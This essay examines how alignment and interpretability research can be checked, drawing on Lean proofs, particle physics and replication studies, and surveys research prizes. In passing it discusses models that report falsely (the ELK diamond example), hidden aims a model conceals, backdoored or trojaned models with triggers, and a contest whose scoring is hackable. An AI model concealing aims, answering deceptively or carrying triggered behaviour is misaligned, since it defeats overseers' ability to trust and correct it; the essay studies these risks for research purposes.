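| Psychology | The same experiment on new people | About as much as the discovery | Most trained psychologists | Often, judging by one large test |
| Neuroscience | Further experiments on other brains | Often as much as the discovery | Laboratories with the equipment | Unknown |
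| Interpretability | Interventions and predictions on the same network | Minutes to months | Anyone, if the model is public | Unknown |
| Other alignment research | Experiments for some of it, argument for the rest | Minutes to years | Sometimes anyone, sometimes a few people who disagree | Unknown |

### Proofs that a computer can check

Each step of a mathematical proof has to follow from earlier ones by fixed rules. Mathematicians usually skip the steps they think obvious and trust the reader to fill them in. In Lean, a programming language for proofs, the author spells out every step and a program checks them all. The check requires no understanding of the subject and gives the same result no matter who runs it.

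Because a computer can check a formal proof, outsiders can take part in assessing a mathematical result. In August 2026 OpenAI published ten mathematical results, each with a proof in Lean. The company noze admitted in *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026) that it had no standing to judge the mathematics, but it could still discuss how far the proofs were guaranteed.

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased AI model, grouped into 372 families of related results. The model had attempted about 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, and a typical result took the equivalent of three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42 per cent of the main results have a Lean proof. To check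 the others, someone had to read the argument.

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day of releasing them. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one, and the other two depended on it, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that OpenAI also revised 14 others. Accounts differ on who caught the mistakes. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI credits its internal audit, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts with finding the error behind the withdrawals. A person had to notice that error, but the proof checker Lean would have rejected the faulty step automatically.

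Those 17 manuscripts are 2.4 per cent of the total, but that isn't an error rate, because few people had read the rest closely. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be right or fixable and some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Infobae reports that he worries about the proofs without a Lean version. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him.

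If each of the 372 families has one main result, about 216 of those results would have no Lean proof. A mathematician who took a week to check each one would need more than four years to check them all. The model took about three hours to produce each result, so checking would take much longer than producing them.

Lean can reverse this. OpenAI said its model took 88 hours to solve the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and that putting the proof into formal language and verifying it took another 17, about a fifth as long. In October OpenAI claimed to have solved part of another famous problem, on the Yang-Mills theory that underlies particle physics, but it has withheld the 1,147-page proof. Five physicists are deciding what to do with it and want to be convinced that it is correct before they release it.

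Lean confirms only that a conclusion follows from the assumptions as written in Lean. A person still has to check that the Lean statement matches the paper's claim and that nobody has added an assumption to make the proof easier. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean proof for Navier-Stokes does not match the written paper. Hansen thinks the Lean version does solve the problem, so the mismatch probably doesn't invalidate the result. OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

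### Particle physics and the second detector

Physicists can't prove that a particle exists, so they count collisions, compare the count with what they would expect without the particle, and calculate how often chance alone would produce an excess that large. By convention, they claim a discovery only at five sigma, an excess of five standard deviations above the expected count, which chance would produce about once in 3.5 million tries.

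The threshold is so strict partly because physicists look in many places. A researcher who checks 1,000 possible masses should expect to find about one coincidence that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of appearing at each mass. At five sigma, the chance of a false alarm anywhere among those 1,000 masses is only about 1 in 3,500.

A five-sigma result is unlikely to be due to chance, but it can still come from faulty equipment. In 2011 the OPERA experiment in Italy reported, at about six sigma, that particles called neutrinos had arrived about 60 nanoseconds earlier than light would have. The main cause was a loose fibre-optic cable, and another detector in the same laboratory found neutrinos travelling no faster than light.

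Physicists therefore want a second experiment that does not share the first one's faults. When they announced the Higgs boson in 2012, two teams with separate detectors had each found it. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who used to work at OpenAI, recalls in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) that Eliezer Yudkowsky had predicted physicists would be wrong about the Higgs. The check was good enough to show that Yudkowsky was mistaken, but it was expensive because the second detector cost about as much as the first.

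### What happened when psychologists repeated 100 studies

Psychologists have traditionally accepted a result if chance would produce one at least as strong less than once in 20 tries. A researcher who tests 20 effects that don't exist then has a 64 per cent chance of "finding" at least one, since 1 − 0.95²⁰ is 0.64. People who try several analyses and report the one that worked can publish false findings without meaning to.

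In 2015 the Open Science Collaboration, a group of 270 researchers, published the results of repeating 100 psychology studies. Ninety-seven per cent of the original studies had reported a statistically significant effect, but only 36 per cent of the repeats found one. The effects in the repeats were also about half as large on average. About half of the studies of memory and perception held up, compared with about a quarter of the studies of social behaviour.

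In psychology, a failed repeat doesn't prove that the original result was wrong, because the second group of people may have differed in some way that mattered. Interpretability researchers, by contrast, can rerun an experiment on the same network with the same prompts and get the same answer every time, so an exact repeat catches mistakes in the code but little else. A finding that depends on the researcher's choice of 50 prompts will still pass. The equivalent of repeating a psychology study with new people would be to use new prompts or a different network.

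Psychologists responded to the failures partly by registering their analyses before collecting data, so that they couldn't later choose the analysis that made their results look best. Interpretability researchers could do the same at almost no cost.

### Neuroscientists' methods on a computer chip

Neuroscientists rarely know the right answer about a brain, so they can't easily tell whether their methods find it. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tried the methods on something people already understood, the MOS 6502 chip used in the Apple I and early Atari games consoles. The chip has 3,510 transistors, which are tiny switches. Enthusiasts had photographed it and built a simulation accurate enough to run games, so Jonas and Kording could record the state of every transistor at every moment.

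They treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's behaviours. First they disabled transistors one at a time and checked whether each game would still start, much as neuroscientists study patients with damage to one part of the brain. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and disabling any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Some transistors stopped only one game. These transistors do simple jobs such as helping to add two numbers, and one game happened to need a particular sum while starting up, so it would be a mistake to conclude that any of them is specific to Donkey Kong.

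Other methods also gave misleading results. Neuroscientists often describe a neuron by what it responds to, such as lines at a certain angle. Jonas and Kording found transistors that responded strongly to the brightness of the last pixel displayed, although they knew that the five transistors shown in their paper had no direct role in setting it. A method for inferring which parts of the chip influence each other got some connections right. But when the chip ran Pitfall, the method missed the influence of the accumulator, which holds results of the chip's arithmetic, on the chip's other small stores of data.

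The analyses found real features of the chip, including its clock signal. They did not come close to the account engineering students learn, in which the chip fetches an instruction, decodes it, carries it out and stores the result. Jonas and Kording concluded that more data would not be enough to understand a brain, since they already had all the data about the chip.

Interpretability researchers have complete access to the systems they study, as in the microprocessor study, and they use some of the same methods. Labelling a neuron by the texts that activate it resembles describing a transistor by the pixels it responds to, and removing attention heads one at a time resembles disabling transistors. The microprocessor study therefore gives reason not to assume that access alone makes findings trustworthy.

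Jonas and Kording suggested two improvements that suit neural networks well. They thought they would have learned more from removing transistors if they could have made the chip repeat a single operation, such as one sum, instead of starting a whole game. Interpretability researchers can do this by choosing their prompts, as Wang and colleagues did with their sentences about Mary and John. Jonas and Kording also suggested testing methods on systems that people already understand, and interpretability researchers now build small networks for this purpose.

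### The dead salmon

In 2009 researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it to judge their emotions. The standard analysis found spots in its brain whose activity seemed related to the task. The analysis tested each of the thousands of spots in the scan separately without allowing for the number of tests, so some were bound to pass by chance.

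*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that many interpretability methods have a similar weakness. Its example uses BERT, a language model from 2018, with random parameters. The experiment fed the model 300 sentences from film reviews and looked for activity related to whether each review was positive. Many patterns passed the usual 1-in-20 test for statistical significance, and a simple probe could tell positive reviews from negative ones better than chance.

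Correcting for the number of tests removes the first of these false findings, as it would have for the salmon. The probe's success is a harder problem, because a random network still passes on some information about the words in its input. A probe that beats guessing may therefore have found information that was present before training. It is fairer to compare the probe's results on the trained network with its results on a random one.

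This comparison takes little computing, and neuroscientists can't do the same because they can't make scrambled copies of a patient's brain. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* suggests running the same analysis on the real network and on, for example, 20 scrambled versions of it. If the real network is no different from the others, it has a 1 in 21 chance of coming first, or 4.8 per cent, which is just under the usual 5 per cent threshold for statistical significance. Some ways of scrambling take no more computing than running the network once.

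Scrambling tells researchers that a pattern comes from training, but not which of several rival explanations of it is right.

### No agreement on a correct explanation

Mathematicians may disagree about whether a proof is elegant or important, but they agree on what a proof is, whereas interpretability researchers don't agree on what counts as an explanation. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that no single correct explanation of a network exists, because the right kind depends on what people want to use it for.

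That needn't make checking a matter of taste. The paper proposes that researchers state three things, which are the questions an explanation should answer, the kinds of explanation they will consider, and how they will measure a wrong answer. They can then give any explanation *e* an error score:

L(*e*) = the average, over all the questions *q*, of D(what the network does on *q*, what *e* predicts for *q*)

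D measures how far the explanation's prediction is from the network's answer. Suppose the questions are 200 comparisons of decimals with certain neurons switched off, and D is 0 when the prediction matches the network's answer and 1 when it doesn't. An explanation that is right on 180 of them has an error of 20/200, or 0.1. Anyone can calculate this and get the same number.

Two researchers may still disagree because they chose different questions, but then readers can see why. If two explanations both score 0.1, the paper recommends reporting both instead of picking one. Researchers can still choose questions that suit their own explanation, and the formula can't prevent this. In mathematics, Lean can check a proof once a person has stated the theorem, but interpretability researchers often disagree about what claim needs checking.

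The paper argues that researchers need evidence to rule out alternative explanations even if they believe that only one explanation is true. They might object that a network carries out a particular computation regardless of what people want to know, but the practical problem would be the same.

### Whether checking is easier than producing

Yudkowsky supports prizes for interpretability research partly because he thinks people can't tell good alignment research from bad in most other areas. He likewise doubts that humans could verify an AI's proposed solutions to alignment. Christiano thinks this is probably wrong. In his experience of research and development, checking work is "much, much easier" than producing it in almost every field. He states this mostly without argument, though elsewhere he has given everyday examples: reviewing a paper takes less work than writing one, and investigators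 often catch fraud with a tiny fraction of the effort that went into it.

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, replies with a case where checking a solution is harder than producing one. Anyone can write a computer program that eventually stops, such as one that prints "hello" and ends. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can work out, for every program, whether it will stop. Wentworth argues that people think checking is easy because they mostly deal with problems for which it is, since those are the problems they can delegate or buy solutions to.

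Christiano answers that a customer doesn't have to accept a doubtful case. If they ask for a pile of sand more than six inches high and get one of 6.0000001 inches, they can ask for a taller one, and if they ask for a program that stops, they can reject any program that doesn't obviously stop.

This works with an honest supplier. Wentworth is more concerned about a supplier who is trying to fool the customer, because the customer then has to rule out every possible trick. He argues that reviewing papers seems easy only because reviewers are allowed to miss mistakes, and that if missing one carried the death penalty, almost nobody would feel competent to review. Christiano replies that nobody would feel competent to write papers either.

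Christiano's best point is that the people who judge a flaw don't have to be the ones who find it. An expert can take weeks to find a security hole in a program, but others can usually confirm it quickly once the expert points it out. Christiano had looked at entries to a contest for programs with hidden malicious behaviour, and thought ordinary people could recognise the tricks once someone showed them. A funder could therefore pay critics to search for flaws and judge only what they found. Wentworth thinks this evidence is weak, because people don't notice the tricks that succeed in fooling them. Christiano suggests looking for flaws that take one hour, ten hours or a hundred to confirm, which would at least show how quickly the difficulty rises.

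On confirming a flaw, Christiano seems to me right for most research, and Wentworth's worry applies to confirming that there are no flaws left.

Paying critics reduces the number of undiscovered flaws but doesn't show whether any remain. Checking research can also be hard even when it is easier than producing it. If a research project takes ten years and an expert needs six months to assess it, Christiano's rule holds, but a funder with 100 such applications would need 50 years of expert time to assess them all.

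Christiano agrees with more of Yudkowsky's complaint than this exchange suggests. He thinks many projects meant to help with alignment make no progress on the main difficulties. He also expects companies will be able to build valuable AI products without solving alignment, so commercial failure won't reliably expose bad research. But he believes researchers can learn a lot from experiments on small examples of alignment failures. He counts interpretability as a source of such feedback because it has standards that nobody can yet meet, and he calls Yudkowsky unreasonably pessimistic about it.

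*Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment* makes a more useful distinction, between alignment research that people can evaluate by experiment or formal proof and conceptual research, for which neither helps much. Plenty of alignment research outside interpretability belongs to the first group. For example, when Anthropic's agents tried to make small models less deceptive, a program scored every attempt. Yudkowsky's contrast is too sharp, because some other alignment research is easy to check and some interpretability research is not.

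### Which interpretability claims are cheap to check

The easiest claims to check are predictions about what a specific change will do to a specific network. For example, anyone who can run Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct can test in minutes the claim that suppressing particular units makes it answer the 9.11 question correctly. A claim that one detector beats another on a fixed set of new examples is just as easy to test. So is a claim that a circuit keeps 87 per cent of the model's score, provided the author specifies exactly what replaced the missing parts.

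Claims about what a neuron or feature means take more work to check. A researcher can test whether a description predicts activity on new text, but people first have to agree on how close the prediction must be and how similar the misleading examples should be to the real ones. Cammarata's 90 per cent figure has this problem.

Showing that a network uses one method and no other is harder still. To support the idea that the model in the 9.11 example reads decimals as dates, a researcher would have to think of other explanations and find prompts that would produce different results under each. For instance, if the model treats the numbers as dates, it might make fewer mistakes with 9.45, which can't be a day in September. Each test takes little effort, but researchers have not agreed on how many are enough.

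Safety often depends on claims that something is absent, such as "this model has no hidden aim", and these are the hardest claims to check. A researcher who thinks a model has a hidden aim can produce prompts that reveal it, and others can try them. Showing that a model has no hidden aim requires ruling out aims that nobody has thought of, in a system that may be good at hiding them.

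## What prizes have achieved, and how one for interpretability could be judged

A prize sponsor has to define what counts as winning in advance. It would be easy to write rules for interpretability claims that are simple to check, such as predictions of what a model will do when someone switches off certain neurons, but few of those claims are worth millions of dollars. Several organisations have run contests in interpretability or nearby parts of AI safety, mostly with small prizes. One paid for dozens of ideas without getting a solution, and in another the winners showed that the task the rules set was impossible.

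### How prizes differ from grants

A funder who gives a grant pays for the work in advance and loses the money if the work fails, whereas with a prize the researcher pays for the work and bears that loss. *Request for Proposals, AI Interpretability (2026)* describes grants from Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation, which offered $300,000 to $1 million for projects of one to three years on detecting and reducing deception in AI models.

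A grantmaker has to judge people and plans but can leave the goal loose and let a project change course if it turns up something unexpected. A prize sponsor can ignore who the entrants are, but has to set the goal early and keep it because people may spend years relying on it. Some prizes avoid setting a goal by rewarding past work. In April 2026 the Breakthrough Prizes paid $3 million for each of six scientific achievements, according to *The 'Oscars of Science'* (2026). A billion dollars would fund prizes at that rate for about 55 years, but they would not direct young physicists to particular problems.

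Entrants also risk not being paid by the sponsor. In 2022 the Future Fund, a charity that depended on the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, offered up to $1.5 million for work that changed its mind about the future of AI. An argument that moved its estimate of the risk from misaligned AI from 15 per cent to 7 or 35 per cent would earn $500,000. FTX then went bankrupt. Beckstead, who had announced the contest, wrote that the prizes would very probably never be paid and suggested that entrants try another funder's contest. Open Philanthropy reported that the first prizes in that contest were $50,000.

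Some sponsors share the risk by funding teams during the contest. Longitude Prize on ALS's *Stage 1 Discovery Award Winners* lists 20 teams working on ALS, a fatal nerve disease, that each received £100,000 at the first stage along with data and technical support. This funding means a team without savings can afford to stay in the contest. But the sponsor has to pick the 20 teams before they have results, and prizes are supposed to make that judgement unnecessary.

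### What a billion dollars would be worth to an entrant

If a billion dollars in prizes, spread over ten years, attracted 2,000 full-time entrants, they would receive an average of $50,000 a year each. Anthropic paid $150 an hour to the researchers who competed with its AI agents, or $300,000 for a 2,000-hour year, and a physicist at a successful hedge fund may well earn more. At $300,000 a year, the same billion would employ 333 people for the decade.

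The average also makes the prizes look better than they are, because most entrants would get nothing. To see how much this matters, suppose each entrant has $20,000 a year from other sources, and that doubling a person's income is worth as much to them whether they start out poor or rich, as economists often assume. A chance *p* of a prize worth *w* a year is then as good as a guaranteed extra income of

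*b* × ((*b* + *w*) / *b*)^*p* − *b*

where *b* is the $20,000. The table applies this to different ways of dividing the billion, treating all entrants as equally likely to win and spreading each prize over the ten years.

| Number of prizes | Value of each | Chance of winning | Average per year | Guaranteed income worth as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | $500,000 | 100% | $50,000 | $50,000 |
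| 200 | $5 million | 10% | $50,000 | $7,700 |
| 20 | $50 million | 1% | $50,000 | $1,100 |
| 1 | $1 billion | 0.05% | $50,000 | $85 |

With 200 prizes, an entrant like this should prefer a grant of $8,000 a year to competing for one. Real people are less cautious than the formula implies, since some overrate their chances and others would enjoy the work anyway. The risk matters much less to people already paid by a university or company that lets them enter, so large prizes would probably attract them more than they would attract physicists who would have to leave a job.

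Finance may also compete for physicists and others who like this kind of problem, since they may be able to do some of the same work there on a trader's salary. Jane Street, a trading firm, published a puzzle in which solvers received all of a network's parameters and had to work out what it did. In *Can you reverse engineer our neural network*, the firm explains that its own researchers sometimes face the same task.

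### The contest on eliciting latent knowledge

In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that does theoretical work on AI safety, ran one of the larger contests, on eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting a model to report information it holds internally. In the Center's standard example, an AI system predicts what a camera pointed at a diamond will show. A thief takes the diamond and feeds the camera a fake picture. The system may hold the information that the diamond is gone, but a program trained to answer questions about the diamond could learn to answer as a person watching the video would, that it is still there.

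The Alignment Research Center wanted a training method that would always produce the honest answer, and it had a list of counterexamples, or imagined situations where a method would fail. Its *Prizes for ELK proposals* offered $5,000 for a method that survived every counterexample on the list, even if the Center could then defeat it with a new one. It also offered up to $50,000 for a promising idea that the Center had not considered.

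The Alignment Research Center received 197 proposals. It awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, totalling $274,000. Nobody won $50,000. The number of good entries surprised the organisers, but most explored approaches they had already thought of. The organisers also admitted to "many fuzzy judgment calls" and to slightly different standards in the two halves of the contest, and said they had no time to correct their mistakes. One entrant objected in the comments that the counterexample used against his idea did not apply to it. A Center researcher acknowledged in reply that he might have misunderstood the proposal.

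Holden Karnofsky, a philanthropic funder who sat on the Center's board, also entered. Alignment Research Center's *ELK First Round Contest Winners* notes that his proposals would have earned $15,000 if board members had been eligible. He estimated that he had spent 20 to 30 hours on the problem. He did not consider his ideas exciting progress on alignment, but he understood the subject much better afterwards.

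This was a success by the Center's standards, because the Center wanted the contest to help people learn enough to contribute. Jacob Hilton, who won $10,000 and a share of another $5,000 in the first round, later joined the Center. He might have joined without a contest, but finding even one such researcher could be worth $274,000. A billion-dollar prize would need a better reason than finding researchers, since a small contest can do that too.

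An earlier contest, the AI Alignment Prize, ran from 2017 to 2019. Entries fell over its four rounds from 40 to 37, 12 and finally 10, according to LessWrong, a website where many alignment researchers publish. The organisers blamed a lack of prestige and the time the contest took them to run.

### Recovering a rule from a network

In 2023 Stephen Casper, then a researcher at MIT, ran a contest with known answers. He complained that interpretability researchers usually chose tasks on which their methods were likely to work. So he invented two rules, trained a small network on each, and challenged others to recover the rules from the networks. He and Neel Nanda offered a reward of $1,500 in donations to charity.

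His first network sorted pictures of handwritten digits into two groups. The rule compared each picture with one image, pixel by pixel, and put the picture in group 1 if the total difference was very small or very large, and in group 0 otherwise. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn, in *Solving the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges*, recovered the rule and tested their account with interventions. The network had developed detectors for the image and for its opposite, and it answered 1 when either responded. The work ran on an ordinary computer with about 13 gigabytes of memory.

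Casper had published the special image as a hint. *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges* reports that one person used the image to find the rule by playing with the network, without doing any interpretability. Casper regretted giving the hint, though he was confident that the winning team would have succeeded without it.

The second network was trained to label pairs of whole numbers by a rule that combined powers, square roots and remainders and was too complicated to guess. The same two researchers worked out how the network operated, but they argue in *Solving the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges* that recovering the rule from it would be intractable because the network never learned the rule. It labelled each pair much like nearby pairs it had seen in training.

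Casper had asked for the rule, so he could have refused the prize. Instead, he declared the challenge solved "with an asterisk", because he thought the explanation was thorough and left little room for improvement. A program comparing entries with his hidden rule would have rejected this one. Such an answer key records what the sponsor trained a network to do, but the network may have learned another way to do most of it.

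Casper and others then ran a contest that avoided this problem. They trained an image classifier to have trojans, which are hidden triggers, such as an ordinary object in a photograph, that make it give a particular wrong answer. Entrants knew the wrong answers and had to name four secret triggers, by any method they liked, for $1,000 each. MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes* lists five successful entries. Two found all four triggers, two found three, and one found one. Nobody had to decide whether an explanation was deep enough, but entrants could name a trigger without explaining how the network responded to it.

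### Contests that a program scores

The ARC Prize, which has no connection with the Alignment Research Center, pays for AI systems that solve unfamiliar puzzles, not for interpretability research. A program marks the entries, so the contest can handle a large number of them. In 2025 it received 15,154 entries from 1,455 teams (ARC Prize, 2025). A judge who spent an hour on each would have needed more than seven years of full-time work.

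The best entry solved 24 per cent of the puzzles, although *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that people without special training can solve all of them. The grand prize required 85 per cent, so nobody won it and the sponsor kept the money for the next contest. ARC Prize (2025) also set aside smaller rewards for progress, with $50,000 for the highest scores and $75,000 for papers that improved understanding of the problem. People judged the papers, and the number submitted rose from 47 to 90 in a year.

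An entrant can score highly because of progress made by others. The 2026 contest uses small video games, some of which the sponsor keeps hidden so that entrants can't memorise them. ARC Prize (2026) awarded a first milestone prize of $37,500 for the best entries by the end of June. The winning team, Tufa Labs, attributed its gains to better language models and the ability to read images, and found that its hand-built tools made the system worse. The third-place entrant wrote several extra components but got his best score with all of them switched off. If an interpretability contest allowed AI agents, its scores might also rise each year mainly because the agents ran on newer models.

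In 2026 the Alignment Research Center began a program-scored contest of its own, with at least $100,000 in prizes. Alignment Research Center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* gives the task. Each entry is an algorithm that receives the parameters of a network with eight hidden layers of 256 units, and has to estimate the network's average output over random inputs. The score is the mean squared error:

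error = average of (estimated output − true average output)²

The obvious method is to run the network on many random inputs and average the results. Ten times as many runs reduce the expected squared error to a tenth, but the contest limits how much arithmetic an entry can do. Within that limit, an algorithm that calculates the average from the network's parameters might do better. The Center is interested because running an AI system on test inputs may never reveal the rare situation in which it would resist human control.

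This contest uses untrained networks with random parameters, so an entry could win without helping anyone explain a language model. The Center hopes to adapt the winning methods to trained networks later. It warns that the program that counts each entry's arithmetic is "definitely hackable", for example by changing the count in the computer's memory. Later rounds will have one prize for the best score and another for the idea the organisers like most.

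### Martian's million dollars

The largest prize specifically for interpretability is $1 million from Martian, a company that builds interpretability tools. Martian announced the prize in December 2025 and does not appear to have named any winners. Some of the money is for grants to promising projects and some is for awards to finished work.

Martian set out four faults that it wanted researchers to fix:

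- Explanations often fail outside the examples they came from, which suggests that they describe a correlation and not the mechanism.
- Engineers rarely rely on interpretability tools, and simpler methods often beat them.
- Successes are narrow. The GPT-2 circuit for Mary and John covers sentences built from a template, but it doesn't explain how the model handles pronouns in ordinary text.
- The methods take enormous effort even on small models. They also mostly study one pass through a network, whereas newer models reason over many steps and use outside tools.

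Martian said it would judge grants and awards by how much progress a paper could make on these problems. A panel could reasonably disagree about that, especially when comparing a paper that makes a method more useful with one that makes an explanation more complete. Martian did ask for new methods to be compared with simple ones, because comparing them only with other interpretability methods would be "grading on a curve". It also asked for tests of whether an intervention had damaged abilities it was supposed to leave alone.

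The prize focuses on models that write code. Martian chose code partly because it is now the largest industrial use of language models, so a success would matter commercially. Code also has exact meanings. A researcher can run a program, stop it at any line and see the value of every variable, then look for those values in the activations of a model predicting what the program does.

Judges could run the code to check whether the model wrote a correct program, which is an advantage over studying essays or jokes. But running it wouldn't show how the model wrote the program, so they would still have to choose between rival explanations.

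### The shortage of good questions

In 2022, before FTX collapsed, several funders were considering much larger alignment prizes. The research organisation Rethink Priorities looked into a contest worth tens of millions of dollars or more and published its findings on the Effective Altruism Forum. The author spent about 16 hours on the work and had no previous experience with prizes. He was mildly in favour of the contest, provided it was run exceptionally well, and concluded that the main thing missing was a question that justified so large a prize.

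Such questions are hard to write, as one of the Future Fund's suggestions shows. It proposed a prize for "reverse engineering 100%" of a network the size of GoogLeNet. GoogLeNet, also called InceptionV1, is the network with the neuron for cats and cars. Six years after researchers first described that neuron, they were arguing about whether it had one meaning or two, so a sponsor could hardly have defined 100 per cent of the network.

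Rethink Priorities thought a sponsor should wait for a question that nearly all alignment researchers accept, that the intended entrants like, and that a sceptic has tried to find flaws in. Writing such a question would take the time of experienced researchers, whom the field also needs as supervisors. Rethink Priorities favoured engineering problems, where an entry either works or doesn't, because outsiders have little reason to spend years on a problem if winning depends on five alignment researchers happening to like the answer.

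The author also estimated how much work the prize money would buy. He started from the Millennium Prizes, which offer $1 million for each of seven mathematical problems. Using another group's guess of a million hours for one problem, he put the total at seven million hours over about 20 years. He then guessed that an alignment prize might attract a fortieth as much work, or 175,000 hours. If the sponsor paid out a billion dollars, each hour would cost about $5,700. At $150 an hour, the same money would buy 38 times as much work.

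These figures are little more than guesses, and the author later doubted that the Millennium Prizes were a fair comparison. He also thought $100 million might attract nearly as many people as a billion, which would lower the cost to about $570 an hour. The Millennium Prizes suggest that money isn't the main attraction. At $7 million for seven million hours, they would cost a dollar an hour. This is presumably because mathematicians already wanted to solve those problems and would be famous if they did.

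A prize that nobody wins costs the sponsor much less than these figures imply. The price per hour also doesn't matter if somebody answers a question worth a billion dollars, but the sponsor has to find such a question first.

### Yudkowsky's prediction market

Yudkowsky's case for prizes depends on people recognising discoveries in interpretability. He gives a rule for recognising an important discovery in his question *By the end of 2026, will we have transparency into any useful internal pattern* on Manifold, a website where people bet play money on future events and the price estimates the probability.

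The answer is yes if anyone finds a pattern inside a large language model whose meaning would have been unfamiliar to AI researchers and cognitive scientists in 2006. Finding where a model stores the location of the Eiffel Tower doesn't count, because older programs could store such facts. Finding a map with coordinates doesn't count either, though Yudkowsky says he would consider it a mighty triumph. He also excludes the nearest-neighbour method, which labels a thing by its resemblance to known examples. So an explanation like the one that won Casper's second challenge probably wouldn't count, even if someone found it in a large language model.

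Other cases are less clear. The small network that learned clock arithmetic added numbers using Fourier transforms. Mathematicians had known about these for almost two centuries by 2006, but few cognitive scientists would have expected anything to add that way. If a large model did the same, one judge could call it an old technique and another a new way of thinking.

Under the rule, Yudkowsky decides such cases by his personal judgement. He has also taken a side, since he says the question is meant to express his view that nobody will understand, by the end of 2026, how language models do what earlier AI could not. He later gave talking like a person as an example of such an ability.

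In May 2026 the market put the chance of a yes at 26 per cent, and the question stays open until the end of the year. The price combines two things:

chance of yes = chance that someone makes the discovery × chance that Yudkowsky accepts it

Traders could have thought a discovery was 52 per cent likely and had an even chance of being accepted if made, or that it was 29 per cent likely and had a 90 per cent chance of being accepted. Physicists deciding whether to enter a prize contest would face the same uncertainty, but they would be risking years of work rather than play money.

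The market does not refute Yudkowsky's claim about checking, because people might agree that a model adds with Fourier transforms and still disagree about whether the finding is new enough to count. A prize judge has to decide both whether a finding is correct and whether it is new enough, and the tests that interpretability researchers have developed mostly help with correctness.

### A prize with a known answer

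A sponsor who wanted to avoid personal judgement could write a rule like this:

> The sponsor makes 40 altered copies of an open-weight language model. Thirty have a hidden behaviour, such as writing insecure code when the user mentions a certain company. The other ten have had similar retraining but have no hidden behaviour. Each entry is a program that receives a copy's parameters. It has one day on a standard computer to produce a prompt that triggers the behaviour, or to report that there is none. The first program to succeed on at least 27 of the 30, with no more than one false alarm among the ten, wins $5 million.

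The sponsor's software can run each prompt and check whether the hidden behaviour appears, so no judging panel is needed. The ten harmless copies stop a program from winning by flagging every model as suspicious.

An entrant could still win without any progress in interpretability. A program might try millions of prompts until the model did something odd, without ever examining the parameters. The sponsor could run the best such program first and make the behaviours too rare for it to find. A program might also take Shone and Dunlap's shortcut of comparing each copy with the public original. To prevent this, the sponsor would have to train new models from scratch and keep the originals secret, which would cost much more.

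A poor program could also win by luck. If such a program has a 2 per cent chance of passing, and 100 teams each enter one, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 87 per cent. Making each apparent winner pass again on 40 new copies would reduce this to about 4 per cent. Even a program that wins on merit might be good only at finding the kinds of flaw that people think of planting.

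### A prize with a panel

A panel could reward discoveries that nobody knows how to plant. Its rule might be:

> The sponsor pays $5 million for an explanation of how an open-weight model does something that no AI system could do in 2006, such as making up a funny joke. Entrants must predict the results of 200 interventions chosen by the judges. The explanation is then public for six months, and anyone who finds a serious flaw in it earns $10,000. The sponsor awards the prize if five of seven judges, at least three of them from outside interpretability, agree that the explanation is right and important.

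Here the judges choose the interventions because entrants would choose easy ones. Critics are paid to find flaws, so the judges mostly have to confirm them.

The easiest way to win without real progress would be to explain something narrower than the rule intended. A team might find the circuit for one kind of pun, predict all 200 interventions correctly, and claim to have explained humour. It could also describe parts of the circuit in terms vague enough to fit many results, such as "surprise". The judges would have to notice either tactic and be willing to refuse $5 million to a team whose predictions had all come true. Entrants would also learn which methods the judges use in their own work and tailor their papers to those methods.

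Judging entries against a known answer is the safer rule for large sums, because its failures are easier to foresee and test for. A small prize judged by a panel could also reward work like the solution to Casper's second challenge, which was valuable because it showed that the expected answer wasn't there. A sponsor could try both for a million dollars each. If the known-answer prize went to a program that never looked at the parameters, the sponsor would have spent a thousandth of Yudkowsky's billion to find out that the rule needed correcting.

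## What physicists have contributed, and what recruits them

Yudkowsky's plan to attract physicists with prizes assumes that they would do good interpretability research. Some physicists have already entered the field without prizes, and their work suggests what others might do.

Physicists have worked on neural networks for decades. Lee (2026), in *Morning of Theoretical Physics*, reports on an Oxford seminar where the physicist Ard Louis described how John Hopfield modelled a neural network as a magnetic system. Geoffrey Hinton extended the idea to create Boltzmann machines, an early kind of network that learns from examples. Louis compared today's language models to steam engines, which engineers built long before thermodynamics helped them make safer and more efficient ones.

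### A fractal that a theory predicted

Physicists developed the theory of computational mechanics to study how predictable chaotic systems are. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024), Shai, Marzen and colleagues used the theory to predict a shape that should appear in a network's activations, then trained a network and looked for the shape.

The network was a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models. Its training text came from a process called Mess3, which Marzen had described in a physics journal in 2017. The process is always in one of three hidden states. At each step it prints A, B or C and may move to another state. The network receives only the letters, so to predict the next one well it has to estimate how likely each hidden state is. Researchers call these three probabilities a belief state.

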